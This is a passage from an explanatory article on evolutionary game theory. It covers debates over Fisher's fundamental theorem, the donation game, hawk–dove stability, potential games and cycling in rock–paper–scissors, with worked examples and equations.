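*Elastic, not plastic species* (2010) raises the more basic objection that evolution may create new obstacles faster than it removes old ones. Suppose sexual selection favours large bodies, which have trouble shedding heat, and the existing variants that improve cooling have harmful side effects. A new cooling variant without side effects allows bodies to grow larger still. That increases the need for cooling, so the harmful variants spread further and average survival drops. The paper cites fossil species that change little for long periods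 as evidence that the streetcar usually stays at its stop. But these species could equally have reached their final stop early, so the fossils cannot show which process is faster.

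## Fisher's fundamental theorem, tested on helpers and non-helpers

The most famous theorem about natural selection seems to rule out the falls in average fitness in the wheat field and the two-gene example. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics and modern statistics, published it in 1930. He wrote that "the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time", where "organism" meant a whole population or species. A variance measures how widely values spread around their average, so it can't be negative. Many geneticists therefore took Fisher to mean that selection never lowers average fitness. They knew of cases in which it does, so they decided that the theorem held only under special conditions.

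Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that these readers had misunderstood which change Fisher meant. Selection changes how common each gene is, and Fisher's theorem concerns only how this would change average fitness if every gene kept its present effect. Fisher attributed the rest of the change in average fitness to the environment, which for him included climate, other species, crowding, and the way a gene's effect depends on the genes around it.

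Price's evidence includes the sentence just before the theorem, where Fisher refers to the increase "due to all changes in gene ratio". Fisher also knew that average fitness can fall. Birch points out that Fisher constructed an example in 1941. Frank (2026) writes in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that in the same year Fisher insisted he had never written about the evolution of average fitness, and wondered why Wright kept linking the theorem to it.

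Price mostly blamed Fisher's prose. He described one of Fisher's definitions as "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". The second edition was even more confusing, because the publisher apparently printed an old passage of the derivation and Fisher's replacement for it one after the other.

### Splitting the change in two

The donation game shows how the theorem can hold while a population gets worse off. Each individual meets a randomly chosen partner. A helper gives up $c$ in fitness to give its partner a benefit $b$, while a non-helper gives nothing. Offspring are of the same type as their parent. If $x$ is the share of helpers, everyone receives $bx$ on average, but only helpers lose $c$. Fitness here is a growth rate with a baseline of zero, so helpers have fitness $bx - c$, non-helpers have fitness $bx$, and average fitness is $(b-c)x$. Helpers' fitness is always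 $c$ lower than non-helpers', so the replicator equation gives $\dot{x} = -c\,x(1-x)$.

Suppose $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and half the population are helpers. Helpers then have a fitness of 0.5 and non-helpers 1.5, for an average of 1. After a tenth of a unit of time, the share of helpers falls to about 0.475. If the two fitnesses had stayed at 0.5 and 1.5, this shift would have raised the average to 1.025. But with fewer helpers, everyone receives a benefit of 1.425 instead of 1.5, so the average falls to 0.95.

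| Part of the change in average fitness | Rate | Rate when $b=3$, $c=1$, $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, with each type's fitness held fixed | $c^2x(1-x)$ | +0.25 |
| Loss of help from others | $-bc\,x(1-x)$ | −0.75 |
| Total | $-c(b-c)\,x(1-x)$ | −0.50 |

The first row is the variance in fitness, as Fisher's theorem requires, and it doesn't contain $b$. If $b$ were 30, the first row would still be 0.25, but the total would be −7.25. If $b$ were 0.5, so that a helper gave up more fitness than it provided, the total would be +0.125. Helpers disappear at the same speed in all three cases.

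The wheat field is also a donation game. A short plant gives up two seeds and, by casting less shade, gives its neighbour six. In the field where half the plants are tall, the variance in seed number is 1 and average fitness is 8. When generations are separate, the theorem's gain is the variance divided by average fitness, so without the extra shade, average fitness would have risen by 0.125 in one season.

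A short calculation gives the same split for any game. Average fitness can change because the types' shares change or because their fitnesses do:

$$\frac{d\bar{f}}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\dot{x}_i + \sum_i x_i\,\dot{f}_i$$

Under the replicator equation, the first sum is $\sum_i x_i f_i(f_i - \bar{f})$, which is the variance in fitness. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives this result for games with two types.

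If fitnesses are constant, the second sum is zero and the old reading is correct. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that, without mutation, average fitness then rises until only the fittest of the original types remain.

The old reading is still in use. *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024) studies species that evolve in response to each other, and concludes that Fisher's theorem does not apply to them because their average fitness can fall as well as rise. Yu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about games. On Price's reading, the theorem applies in both cases, but only to the first sum.

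### Additive genetic variance

Helpers always have helpers as offspring, so the theorem uses the whole variance in fitness. With sexual reproduction, it uses only the additive genetic variance. For one gene, we can find this by plotting each genotype's fitness against its number of copies of a variant and fitting a straight line, giving common genotypes more weight. The slope is the variant's average effect, or how much an extra copy typically changes fitness. The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitness values on the line.

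In the sickle-cell example, people with no, one and two copies of S have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2. While S is rare, hardly anyone has two copies, so the line rises by about 0.1 per copy. When S reaches its resting frequency of one in nine, just enough people have two copies to make the line flat. Fitness still varies from person to person, with a variance of about 0.008, but the additive genetic variance is zero, so Fisher's part of the change is also zero, as it should be for a population at rest.

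Frank gives a short proof for organisms that carry one copy of each gene. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of variant $i$ and $\beta_i$ its average effect, with a constant $\beta_0$ for the fitness of an individual that has none of these variants (so $p_0 = 1$). Average fitness is then $\sum_i \beta_i p_i$, and over one generation it changes by

$$\Delta\bar{f} = \sum_i \beta_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_i p_i'\,\Delta\beta_i$$

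where $p_i'$ is the new frequency. The first sum is Fisher's part. If average fitness starts at 1, selection changes each $p_i$ by the covariance between fitness and having that variant. Multiplying these covariances by the average effects and adding them up gives the covariance between fitness and the fitted values. A best-fitting line leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the fitted values, so this covariance is just the variance of the fitted values.

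In this formula, the average effect of the helping gene stays at $-c$ throughout the helpers' game. Only $\beta_0$, the starting level everyone shares, goes down. It equals $bx$.

### Is the partial change what selection does?

Price proved that Fisher was right but found the result disappointing. Selection, in Fisher's sense, always improves fitness under "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". But the conditions keep changing, and Price thought average fitness was "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard.

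In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) argues in detail that Fisher's part is the effect of selection. In one of his examples, individuals with two, one and no copies of a variant have fitnesses of 1.2, 1 and 0.9, and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. Average fitness rises in a year by 0.007 if they mate at random and by 0.022 if they all fertilize themselves, but Fisher's part is 0.011 in both cases.

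The rest comes mainly from how mating sorts genes into pairs. If the three numbers were heights and everyone were equally fit, average height would still fall by 0.004 under random mating and rise by 0.010 under self-fertilization. Selection can't act without differences in fitness, so Grafen concludes that this sorting is not selection. He adds that a species could switch to self-fertilization and back without its organisms becoming less well built, whereas the differences between humans and chimpanzees probably come from changes in gene frequencies.

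This is a good argument about sorting, but it doesn't cover the helpers, because they breed true and there is nothing to sort. If helpers and non-helpers were equally fit, their shares would stay the same and the −0.75 would vanish, which suggests that selection causes the loss. Grafen excludes such changes for another reason. He argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of selection should use current fitnesses and leave out what happens to them afterwards. He also points out that average fitness never changes in a population that crowding keeps at a constant size, yet adaptations evolve there just as fast.

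Grafen thinks Price's hope for a fixed standard may be illusory, because a new competitor or pathogen changes what counts as good design. That is true of many real environments. In the helpers' game, however, the population's growth rate works as a fixed standard, and selection lowers it.

Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, defends Fisher by comparing selection to generals who always fight the last war. They are never quite ready for the next one, but their weapons and tactics improve. His example is the sex ratio. When there are too many females, mothers who produce more sons have higher fitness, but as males become more common, each son faces more competitors and part of the gain is lost. Queller admits that leaving out this loss is "a bit of a cheat", since selection caused it too. He thinks the simplicity is worth it, partly because such side effects are typically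 smaller than the direct effect. In the donation game, however, the side effect is $b/c$ times as large as the direct effect, so it is larger whenever the benefit $b$ exceeds the cost $c$.

Birch doesn't accept that Fisher's part is the change due to selection. Selection removes helpers, and removing helpers reduces the help everyone gets, so selection causes both effects. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that Fisher's part is what selection does in a constant environment. Birch replies that this claim is empty when fitness is frequency-dependent, because selection can't change the frequencies without changing the environment. He concludes that the theorem doesn't support MAX-B, the claim that selection reliably raises average fitness.

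In *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Ewens and Lessard (2015) are unhappy with calling Fisher's part the change due to selection or the change due to gene frequencies. They also assess the theorem's long-term relevance negatively. Grafen objects that they never discuss how else to separate selection from the rest of evolution. They replied in 2019, and he later reported that they remained unconvinced.

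Birch reports another interpretation by Warren Ewens, who suggests that Fisher's part is the change one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. Lessard argues that it is the change that stays the same however genes are reshuffled. These interpretations explain why the 0.011 in Grafen's example is the same under both mating systems. But they don't single out the +0.25 in the helpers' game, where mating plays no part and one can calculate the whole −0.50 without knowing who mates with whom.

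Frank sees no way to resolve the dispute and recommends understanding both sides. He notes in favour of partial changes that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, also adjusts each parameter as if the others stayed fixed. But in gradient descent on a fixed measure of error, small enough steps make the resulting inaccuracy negligible. In the helpers' game, the neglected loss is three times the gain no matter how small the step.

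Ewens subtitled a 2024 article on the theorem "the end of a story", but he still calls the theorem "certainly the most controversial" result in its branch of population genetics. The dispute is mostly over what to call the numbers, since both sides accept the mathematics. It doesn't matter much for maximization, because even if only the +0.25 counts as selection, the helpers disappear and average fitness falls to zero. Grafen claims only that selection improves fitness, and leaves for separate discussion whether organisms act as if they were maximizing it.

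### Completing Fisher's own model

Fisher didn't expect average fitness to keep rising. If fitness is a growth rate, a species whose average stays well above zero will eventually overrun the earth, and one whose average stays below zero will die out. A few pages after the theorem, he gave an equation for the total change:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C}$$

Here $M$ is average fitness, $W$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, and $D$ is the rate at which the environment deteriorates. The last term is the effect of increasing crowding, and $C$ is a constant.

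Fisher assumed that $W$ and $D$ stay constant. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, drops this assumption and derives the equation from an explicit model. Individuals differ in a trait such as body size, the best size changes steadily over time, and fitness falls the further an individual is from it. Let $V$ be the genetic variance in size, $\ell$ the distance between average and best size, $v$ the speed at which the best size changes, and $\mu^2$ the rate at which mutation adds variance. A larger $\tau$ means weaker selection. Then

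$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{\ell^2V}{\tau^4} - \frac{v\,\ell}{\tau^2} - \frac{M}{C} + \frac{V^2}{2\tau^4} - \frac{\mu^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The first three terms correspond to Fisher's. The fourth is a gain from removing extreme individuals, which narrows the range of sizes, and the fifth is a loss from mutations that widen it again. In the long run, the population stays a constant distance, $v\tau/\mu$, behind the best size. Selection keeps raising average fitness, but the changing environment lowers it by the same amount, so it stays at zero.

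The fourth term is a problem for Fisher's theorem, which leaves it out even though it is an effect of selection and raises average fitness. Grafen concedes that equating the additive genetic variance with the effect of selection "is not quite right". He would limit the theorem to directional selection, which shifts the average of a trait.

His model also cannot represent helpers, since individuals affect each other only through total population size. In Fisher's equation, the lost help would have to be counted in $D$. The "deterioration of the environment" would then be $bc\,x(1-x)$, and it would stop as soon as selection did.

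### Looking for a substitute

Some theorists keep the variance but replace average fitness with something else. Baez uses the speed at which the mix of types changes, measured in Shahshahani's distance. The square of this speed equals the variance in fitness, even when fitness depends on the numbers of every type. In the half-helper population, the squared speed is 0.25, with no second term to subtract. But the total distance a population has travelled increases whichever way the mix changes.

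Yu and colleagues propose a quantity for finite populations, where shares also change by chance, a process called genetic drift. They compare how likely a population is to reach a particular mix under weak selection and drift with how likely it is to get there by drift alone. For a population that starts with a share $x_0$ of helpers and reaches $x$, their ratio is proportional to

$$\exp\left[\frac{Nwc}{2}\,(x_0 - x)\right]$$

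where $N$ is the size of the population and $w$ the strength of selection. They show that in large populations the expected value of such a ratio rises over time.

They make an exception for games, such as the donation game, in which the difference in fitness between the two types is the same in every mix. They write that fitness has no variance in these games and that the expected ratio stays constant. This is a mistake, because helpers are always worse off by $c$, so the variance is positive. Substituting that constant disadvantage into their equation shows that the expected ratio rises here as well.

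Even so, the ratio doesn't measure how well the population is doing. It grows as helpers disappear. Like the variance and Baez's speed, it also doesn't depend on $b$, so it has the same value whether the population is losing help worth 3 or 30.

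## The hawk–dove contest: stability without maximum average fitness

In the wheat field and the donation game, the same type has the higher fitness in every mix, so selection carries it to nearly 100%. Fights between animals can work differently, because the best way to fight may depend on how the opponents fight. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals fight with so much restraint, rather than to the death, when a male that wins gains mates or territory. (Price is the same George Price who reinterpreted Fisher's theorem.) In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel to fight.

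The accepted explanation for why animals hold back in fights was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many of them and so endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this, because selection between groups works only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for an advantage to the individual that holds back.

Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Winning scored 60 points, a serious injury scored −100, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. A "hawk" always used dangerous tactics, a "mouse" never used them and fled if its opponent did, and a "retaliator" fought harmlessly unless its opponent turned dangerous. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 and a mouse +19.5, so mice could invade. Among retaliators, a hawk averaged −18.1 and a retaliator 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded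 that limited fighting benefits the individual as well as the species, but in a simpler game, a strategy can benefit one without benefiting the other.

### Half hawks, half doves

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reduces the strategies to two. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured. A dove only displays, and it retreats if its opponent escalates. Suppose winning the prize adds 2 offspring and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, one wins and the other is injured, so each averages $(2-4)/2 = -1$. When two doves meet, each wins half the time and averages 1.

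| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk averages $-p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p$ and a dove averages $1-p$. Hawks therefore average $1-2p$ more than doves. This advantage is positive when hawks are less than half the population and negative when they are more than half, so selection moves the population toward an even mix from either side. For a prize $V$ and a loss $D$ from injury, the stable share of hawks is $V/D$. If $V$ is greater than $D$, every animal escalates.

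The average payoff is easy to find by counting injuries. Each contest yields one prize, worth 1 per contestant. Only a fight between two hawks leads to an injury, which costs 2 per contestant, and such fights make up $p^2$ of all contests. The average payoff is therefore $1 - 2p^2$. (The last column of the next table is for a different quantity, discussed below.)

| Share of hawks $p$ | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff | $p - p^2$ |
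|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The average payoff at the stable mix is 0.5, half that of a population made up only of doves. As a population evolves toward the stable mix, its average payoff falls if hawks were initially rarer than in that mix and rises if they were more common. Replacing one hawk with a dove at the stable mix would raise the average payoff, so the average is not at a maximum there.

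The stable average can also respond to the payoffs in odd ways. If the loss from injury doubles from 4 to 8, the share of hawks drops to a quarter and the average rises to 0.75. If the prize instead goes up from 2 to 3 while the loss from injury stays at 4, the share of hawks rises to three quarters and the average drops to 0.375, so the more valuable prize leaves every animal worse off.

### Best responses and evolutionary stability

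Write $E(J, I)$ for the payoff to strategy $J$ against strategy $I$. At a Nash equilibrium where everyone plays $I$, $E(I,I) \ge E(J,I)$ for every $J$. An ESS has to meet a stricter standard. For every alternative $J$, one of two conditions must hold:

1. $E(I,I) > E(J,I)$, or
2. $E(I,I) = E(J,I)$ and $E(I,J) > E(J,J)$.

The second condition applies when a mutant does exactly as well as everyone else. Such a mutant can become more common by chance, until mutants often meet each other. If the established strategy does better against mutants than mutants do against each other, selection then makes the mutants rarer again.

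Maynard Smith and Price counted the retaliator as an ESS, but it fails the second condition under the payoffs they published. Retaliators and mice never start a dangerous fight, so both average 29.0 in any mixture of the two, and mice can accumulate by chance. Once mice exceed about 7%, the prober-retaliator can spread. This strategy occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent does not hit back.

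Their table also contains a second stable outcome, which Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975. It is a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which escalate but back down if the opponent escalates in return. The published payoffs imply a mixture of about 58% hawks, with an average payoff of about 20.4, compared with 29.0 in a population of retaliators. Maynard Smith and Parker say that which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

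In the hawk–dove game, an animal that plays hawk with probability $q$, in a population with a share $p$ of hawks, has an expected payoff of

$$1 - p + q(1 - 2p)$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is 0.5 whatever the value of $q$. Every alternative ties with the half-hawk strategy, so everything depends on the second condition. In a population that plays hawk with probability $q$, the half-hawk strategy beats the residents by

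$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q\right)(1 - 2q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2q)^2$$

which is positive unless $q$ is already one half. The half-hawk strategy is therefore an ESS.

Hawks and doves must earn the same at a mixed equilibrium, because if hawks earned more, they would spread and change the mix. Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that all the pure strategies (those that do one thing every time) in a mixed ESS earn the same. In *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games*, Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001) picture expected payoff as a landscape that tilts as the population changes. With 25% hawks, an animal's expected payoff rises with its own tendency to escalate, and with 75% it falls. At the ESS the landscape is flat, so an animal's tendency to escalate doesn't affect its expected payoff.

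Each animal in the stable mix does as well as it can given what the others do, but only in the weak sense that either strategy would do equally well. Birch's MAX-C, the claim about individual strategies, holds in this weak sense, while MAX-A fails because the population's average fitness would be higher with fewer hawks.

At a mixed ESS the fitness landscape is flat, so the types that coexist should be equally fit. If selection had taken the population to a fixed peak instead, the common type should be fitter than rare variants. Meszéna and colleagues cite field studies that found each pattern, so a biologist who finds two types equally fit cannot conclude that selection is absent.

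An even mix can arise because every animal escalates half the time, or because half the animals always escalate. With two strategies, the stable share is the same either way. Maynard Smith and Parker warn that with three or more, the ESS conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a mixture of pure types to be stable, though they seem to be a good indicator.

### Waiting contests and ownership

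The loss can be larger than in the hawk–dove game. Maynard Smith and Price also considered animals that cannot injure each other, so that whichever waits longer wins. Both pay for the time until the loser gives up. No fixed waiting time is stable, since a mutant that waited slightly longer would win every contest. (If the wait costs more than the prize is worth, giving up at once is better still.) The ESS is to vary unpredictably, so that the highest cost $m$ an animal will bear has the probability density

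$$\frac{1}{V}\,e^{-m/V}$$

An animal that gives up immediately neither gains nor loses anything. Since all strategies in the mix have the same payoff, the average payoff is zero, and waiting uses up the whole value of the prize.

The loss can vanish, however, if the contestants differ in a way both can recognize. Maynard Smith and Parker suppose that one animal found the site first and the other came later, and that this affects neither their strength nor the value of the site. In the hawk–dove game, "escalate if first, retreat if second" is then an ESS. Animals that follow this rule never have a costly fight with each other, and if each is first half the time, they average 1, as much as a population of doves. The half-hawk strategy is no longer stable, because animals following the new rule average 0.5 against it, as with any strategy, but 1 against each other. The opposite rule, under which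 the first arrival gives way, is just as stable.

Whether a stable state falls short of the highest average fitness therefore depends on which strategies are possible. Maynard Smith and Parker stress that a strategy can be an ESS only relative to a specified set of alternatives.

### The quantity that selection does increase

Selection does increase one quantity in the basic hawk–dove game, $p-p^2$. The slope of this quantity is $1-2p$, which is also how much more a hawk earns than a dove. Selection therefore adds hawks when they make up less than half the population and removes them when they make up more. Both changes raise $p-p^2$, so as long as both types are present, it keeps rising until it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the stable mix.

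Game theorists call this a potential function, by analogy with physics, where the slope of a potential gives the force on a particle. Here the slope gives the advantage of one type over another. A game with such a function is called a potential game.

Splitting each payoff into two parts shows what $p-p^2$ measures. The first part is 1 for both contestants if they behave differently and 0 if they behave alike. The second part is 1 for an animal whose opponent is a dove and $-1$ for one whose opponent is a hawk. A hawk that meets a dove gets $1+1=2$, a dove that meets a dove gets $0+1=1$, and the two parts also add up to the other two entries in the payoff table.

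An animal's own behaviour has no effect on the second part, so it cannot influence which type spreads. The first part averages $2p(1-p)$, which is the chance that two contestants behave differently. Selection maximizes this chance because it is twice the potential. As the population moves from all doves to the stable mix, the first part rises from 0 to 0.5 while the second falls from 1 to 0.

*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) describes the same split for all potential games. Each player's payoff is the sum of a term common to all players and a term that depends only on what the others do. When the second term is missing, as it is for the single gene with constant fitnesses, the potential is half the average fitness, and selection raises both.

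Potentials also clarify Fisher's theorem. Harper explains that under the replicator equation, a potential rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. This is the partial change that Fisher attributed to selection. In the donation game, helpers always have a disadvantage of $c$, so the potential is $-cx$, and the "gain" of 0.25 reflects only how fast helpers are disappearing. In the wheat field, the potential is $2x$, twice the share of tall plants, and selection maximizes it by filling the field with them.

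### Testing for a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition of a potential in 1996, for games with a finite number of players. When one player alone changes strategy, the potential must change by exactly as much as that player's payoff. They proved that a game has a potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses add up to zero around every loop of four moves, in which one player switches, a second switches, and then each switches back in turn. Starting with two doves, the first player gains 1 by becoming a hawk, and the second then loses 1 by doing the same. The first gains 1 by going back to dove, and the second loses 1 by going back too, for a total of zero.

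Sandholm (2001), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, extended the idea to large populations. He proved that the potential rises under any process in which, whenever the mix of strategies is changing, their growth rates are positively correlated with their payoffs. Such processes include the replicator equation and some models of how people adjust their choices. A population in a potential game therefore cannot cycle under these processes.

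With two strategies a potential always exists, since one can integrate the difference between the two payoffs, as was possible with $1-2p$. With three or more, the payoffs have to fit together. Adding individuals of type $j$ must change type $i$'s payoff by as much as adding type $i$ changes type $j$'s, apart from effects that are the same for all types. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, states this in several equivalent forms, one of which goes back to Josef Hofbauer in 1985. If $a_{ij}$ is the payoff to type $i$ against type $j$, then for any three types

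$$a_{ij} + a_{jk} + a_{ki} = a_{ik} + a_{kj} + a_{ji}$$

Each side contains one payoff earned against each of the three types. If a type harms all its opponents equally, as tall wheat does by shading them, the harm appears once on each side and cancels.

The simulated contests of 1973 fail this test. For mice, hawks and bullies, the two sums are 174.1 and 104.4, so the contest has no potential. Rock–paper–scissors, in which populations can cycle, has no potential either.

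Road traffic passes the test. An extra driver on one route delays drivers on another only on the streets the two routes share, and the delay is the same in the other direction. The course handout *Recitation 8 Notes* gives an example with two roads. Suppose a share $x$ of drivers use a short road, which takes $x$ hours, while the rest use a long road, which always takes one hour. The short road saves $1-x$ hours, so the potential is $x - x^2/2$. It is highest when everyone uses the short road, and every trip then takes an hour. If the drivers split evenly, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll on the short road that drivers consider equivalent to half an hour of driving would produce this split.

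Drivers can also reach the best split without a toll. Sandholm shows that they do so if every street is equally sensitive to congestion, because the potential is then proportional to the total payoff. If the long road took $2(1-x)$ hours instead of always taking one, two thirds of the drivers would choose the short road. Everyone would drive for 40 minutes, which is the lowest possible average.

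## The rock–paper–scissors game: when selection cycles

Rock–paper–scissors is the simplest game without a potential. Rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but paper beats rock, so the relation is non-transitive. Some lizards and bacteria compete this way.

Suppose each member of a population always plays rock, always plays paper, or always plays scissors. A win adds 1 to its growth rate, a loss subtracts $b$, and a tie changes nothing.

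| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to rock | 0 | $-b$ | 1 |
| Payoff to paper | 1 | 0 | $-b$ |
| Payoff to scissors | $-b$ | 1 | 0 |

In the test for a potential, the three losses add up to $-3b$ and the three wins add up to 3, so the two sums differ if $b > 0$.

With shares $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$, rock's fitness is $x_S - b\,x_P$, paper's is $x_R - b\,x_S$ and that of scissors is $x_P - b\,x_R$. Average fitness is

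$$\bar{f} = (1-b)\,m, \qquad m = x_Rx_P + x_Px_S + x_Sx_R$$

where $m$ is half the chance that two random individuals are of different types.

The product of the three shares, $x_Rx_Px_S$, shows where the population is heading. It is largest, at 1/27, when the types are equally common, and it is zero when any type is missing. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Under the replicator equation each type grows at its fitness minus average fitness, so the product grows at the rate

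$$(f_R + f_P + f_S) - 3\bar{f} = (1-b)(1-3m)$$

Since the shares add up to 1, the last factor can also be written as

$$1 - 3m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_R-x_P)^2 + (x_P-x_S)^2 + (x_S-x_R)^2\right]$$

This is positive in every mix except the even one, where it is zero, so the direction depends only on $b$. The next table gives the growth rates in a population with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors.

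| Loss $b$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of shares | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.105 | +0.245 | −0.105 | +0.035 | 0.155 |
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.09 | +0.41 | −0.39 | −0.07 | −0.31 |

If a loss lowers fitness by less than a win raises it, the product rises and the population spirals inward to the even mix. If the two effects are equal, the product stays constant and the population travels around a closed loop. If a loss lowers fitness by more, the product falls toward zero and the population spirals outward, passing close to all rock, all paper and all scissors in turn. When $b = 2$, each type dominates for about twice as long as the one before it. A real population would soon lose one type by chance, and then whichever of the remaining two beats the other would take over.

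### Progress against the last opponent

When $b = 1$, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the game is zero-sum and the average payoff is zero in every mix. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock replaces scissors. Each newcomer beats the type it displaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it started, and its average payoff has stayed at zero throughout.

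For other values of $b$ the average payoff does vary, but it still predicts the population's path poorly. When $b$ is below 1, the average payoff is highest at the even mix, where the population eventually settles, but it can fall along the way. With $b = 0.5$ and a population of 30% rock, 69% paper and 1% scissors, it falls because paper is displacing rock and more contests end in ties. When $b$ is above 1, the even mix is still a Nash equilibrium, but it has the lowest average payoff of any mix.

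### Relative entropy

The product of shares is closely related to a standard measure of how far a population is from an equilibrium, called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\hat{x}_i$ are the equilibrium shares, it is

$$D = \sum_i \hat{x}_i \ln\frac{\hat{x}_i}{x_i}$$

It measures how badly the current shares would predict random draws from the equilibrium mix. For small departures, it is half the squared Shahshahani distance. In rock–paper–scissors all three equilibrium shares are 1/3, so

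$$D = -\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\left(27\,x_Rx_Px_S\right)$$

Relative entropy is zero at the even mix and grows without limit as any type disappears. It moves in the opposite direction to the product, so it is a Lyapunov function when $b$ is below 1 and a conserved quantity when $b$ equals 1.

Harper shows that under the replicator equation, relative entropy falls at a rate equal to the advantage that an individual playing the equilibrium mix would have over the population average. In rock–paper–scissors, an individual who plays each move a third of the time earns $(1-b)/3$ against any population. When $b$ is below 1, this is more than the average in every uneven mix, so the even mix is an ESS. When $b$ equals 1, this individual and the population average both earn zero, so relative entropy stays constant and the population does not approach the even mix. More generally, an equilibrium that contains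 every type is an ESS exactly when relative entropy is a Lyapunov function near it.

Relative entropy falls as the net result of three changes, each of which depends on who meets whom. Reducing it is not a goal of any type. In the first row of the table of growth rates, scissors are the rarest type, so adding scissors would reduce relative entropy fastest, but scissors become even rarer because too few opponents play paper.

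When $b$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, each type still beats and loses to the same opponents, and the population still cycles in the same direction, but relative entropy now rises instead of falling. Even at $b = 0.9$, the distance from the even mix shrinks by only about 17% per cycle once the population is close to it, so the population mostly moves around the even mix rather than toward it. When $b$ equals 1, relative entropy stays at a value set by how uneven the starting mix was. No type's growth rate depends on that value, and populations with very different values all have an average payoff of zero.

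### The part of a game that goes in circles

In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) split any game with finitely many players and strategies into three parts. They draw a point for each combination of moves, connect points that differ in only one player's move, and label each connection with that player's gain from switching.

In the potential part, these gains are differences in the value of a single function, as if all players shared one objective. In the harmonic part, the gains from all the switches available from any combination of moves add up to zero. If one switch would be a loss, another must be a gain, so harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium in which everyone sticks to one move. The third part, called nonstrategic, depends only on what the others do, like the shade in the wheat field, so it doesn't affect anyone's incentives.

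Their formula for two-player games splits rock–paper–scissors as follows.

| | Winner | Loser | Each player in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic part | $(1-b)/3$ | $(1-b)/3$ | $(1-b)/3$ |
| Potential part | $(1-b)/6$ | $(1-b)/6$ | $-(1-b)/3$ |
| Harmonic part | $(1+b)/2$ | $-(1+b)/2$ | 0 |
| Total | 1 | $-b$ | 0 |

The harmonic part makes the population cycle, and the potential part determines whether it spirals in or out. When $b$ is below 1, the potential part rewards both players for making different moves, which favours an even mix. When $b$ is above 1, it rewards them for making the same move, which favours a population of one type. When $b$ equals 1, only the harmonic part is left.

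*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this split to score how close a game is to having a potential, with harmonic games scoring zero. The score doesn't determine whether a population will converge, because a game can have a potential part and still cycle. Suppose $b = 1$, but the stakes double when paper meets rock. The game is still zero-sum, but under Candogan and colleagues' formula it now has a potential part. The equilibrium moves to 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and the population circles this new mix without getting closer.

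### Recurrence and time averages

With more than three types, the path need not be a simple loop. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that in a zero-sum game, the replicator equation is recurrent if and only if some equilibrium contains every type. Recurrent means that from almost every starting mix, the population returns arbitrarily close to that mix infinitely often. If no equilibrium contains every type, the types that appear in no equilibrium die out.

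Some versions of the children's game add a well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Rock gets the same results as the well against paper and scissors, but worse results against rock and the well. Selection therefore eliminates rock permanently, and the population then cycles among paper, scissors and well.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves recurrence for a family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games, again if some equilibrium uses every strategy. The learners favour strategies that have done well so far, with a penalty that keeps them from concentrating on one too quickly. The proof follows a cloud of possible starting points. In suitable coordinates, the cloud keeps its volume as it moves, and a conserved quantity, which plays the role of relative entropy, keeps it within a bounded region. The cloud must therefore eventually overlap its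 earlier positions, so nearly every path keeps returning close to where it started.

Although the population doesn't settle, its average over time does. When $b = 1$, rock's growth rate is $x_S - x_P$, so over a period of length $T$,

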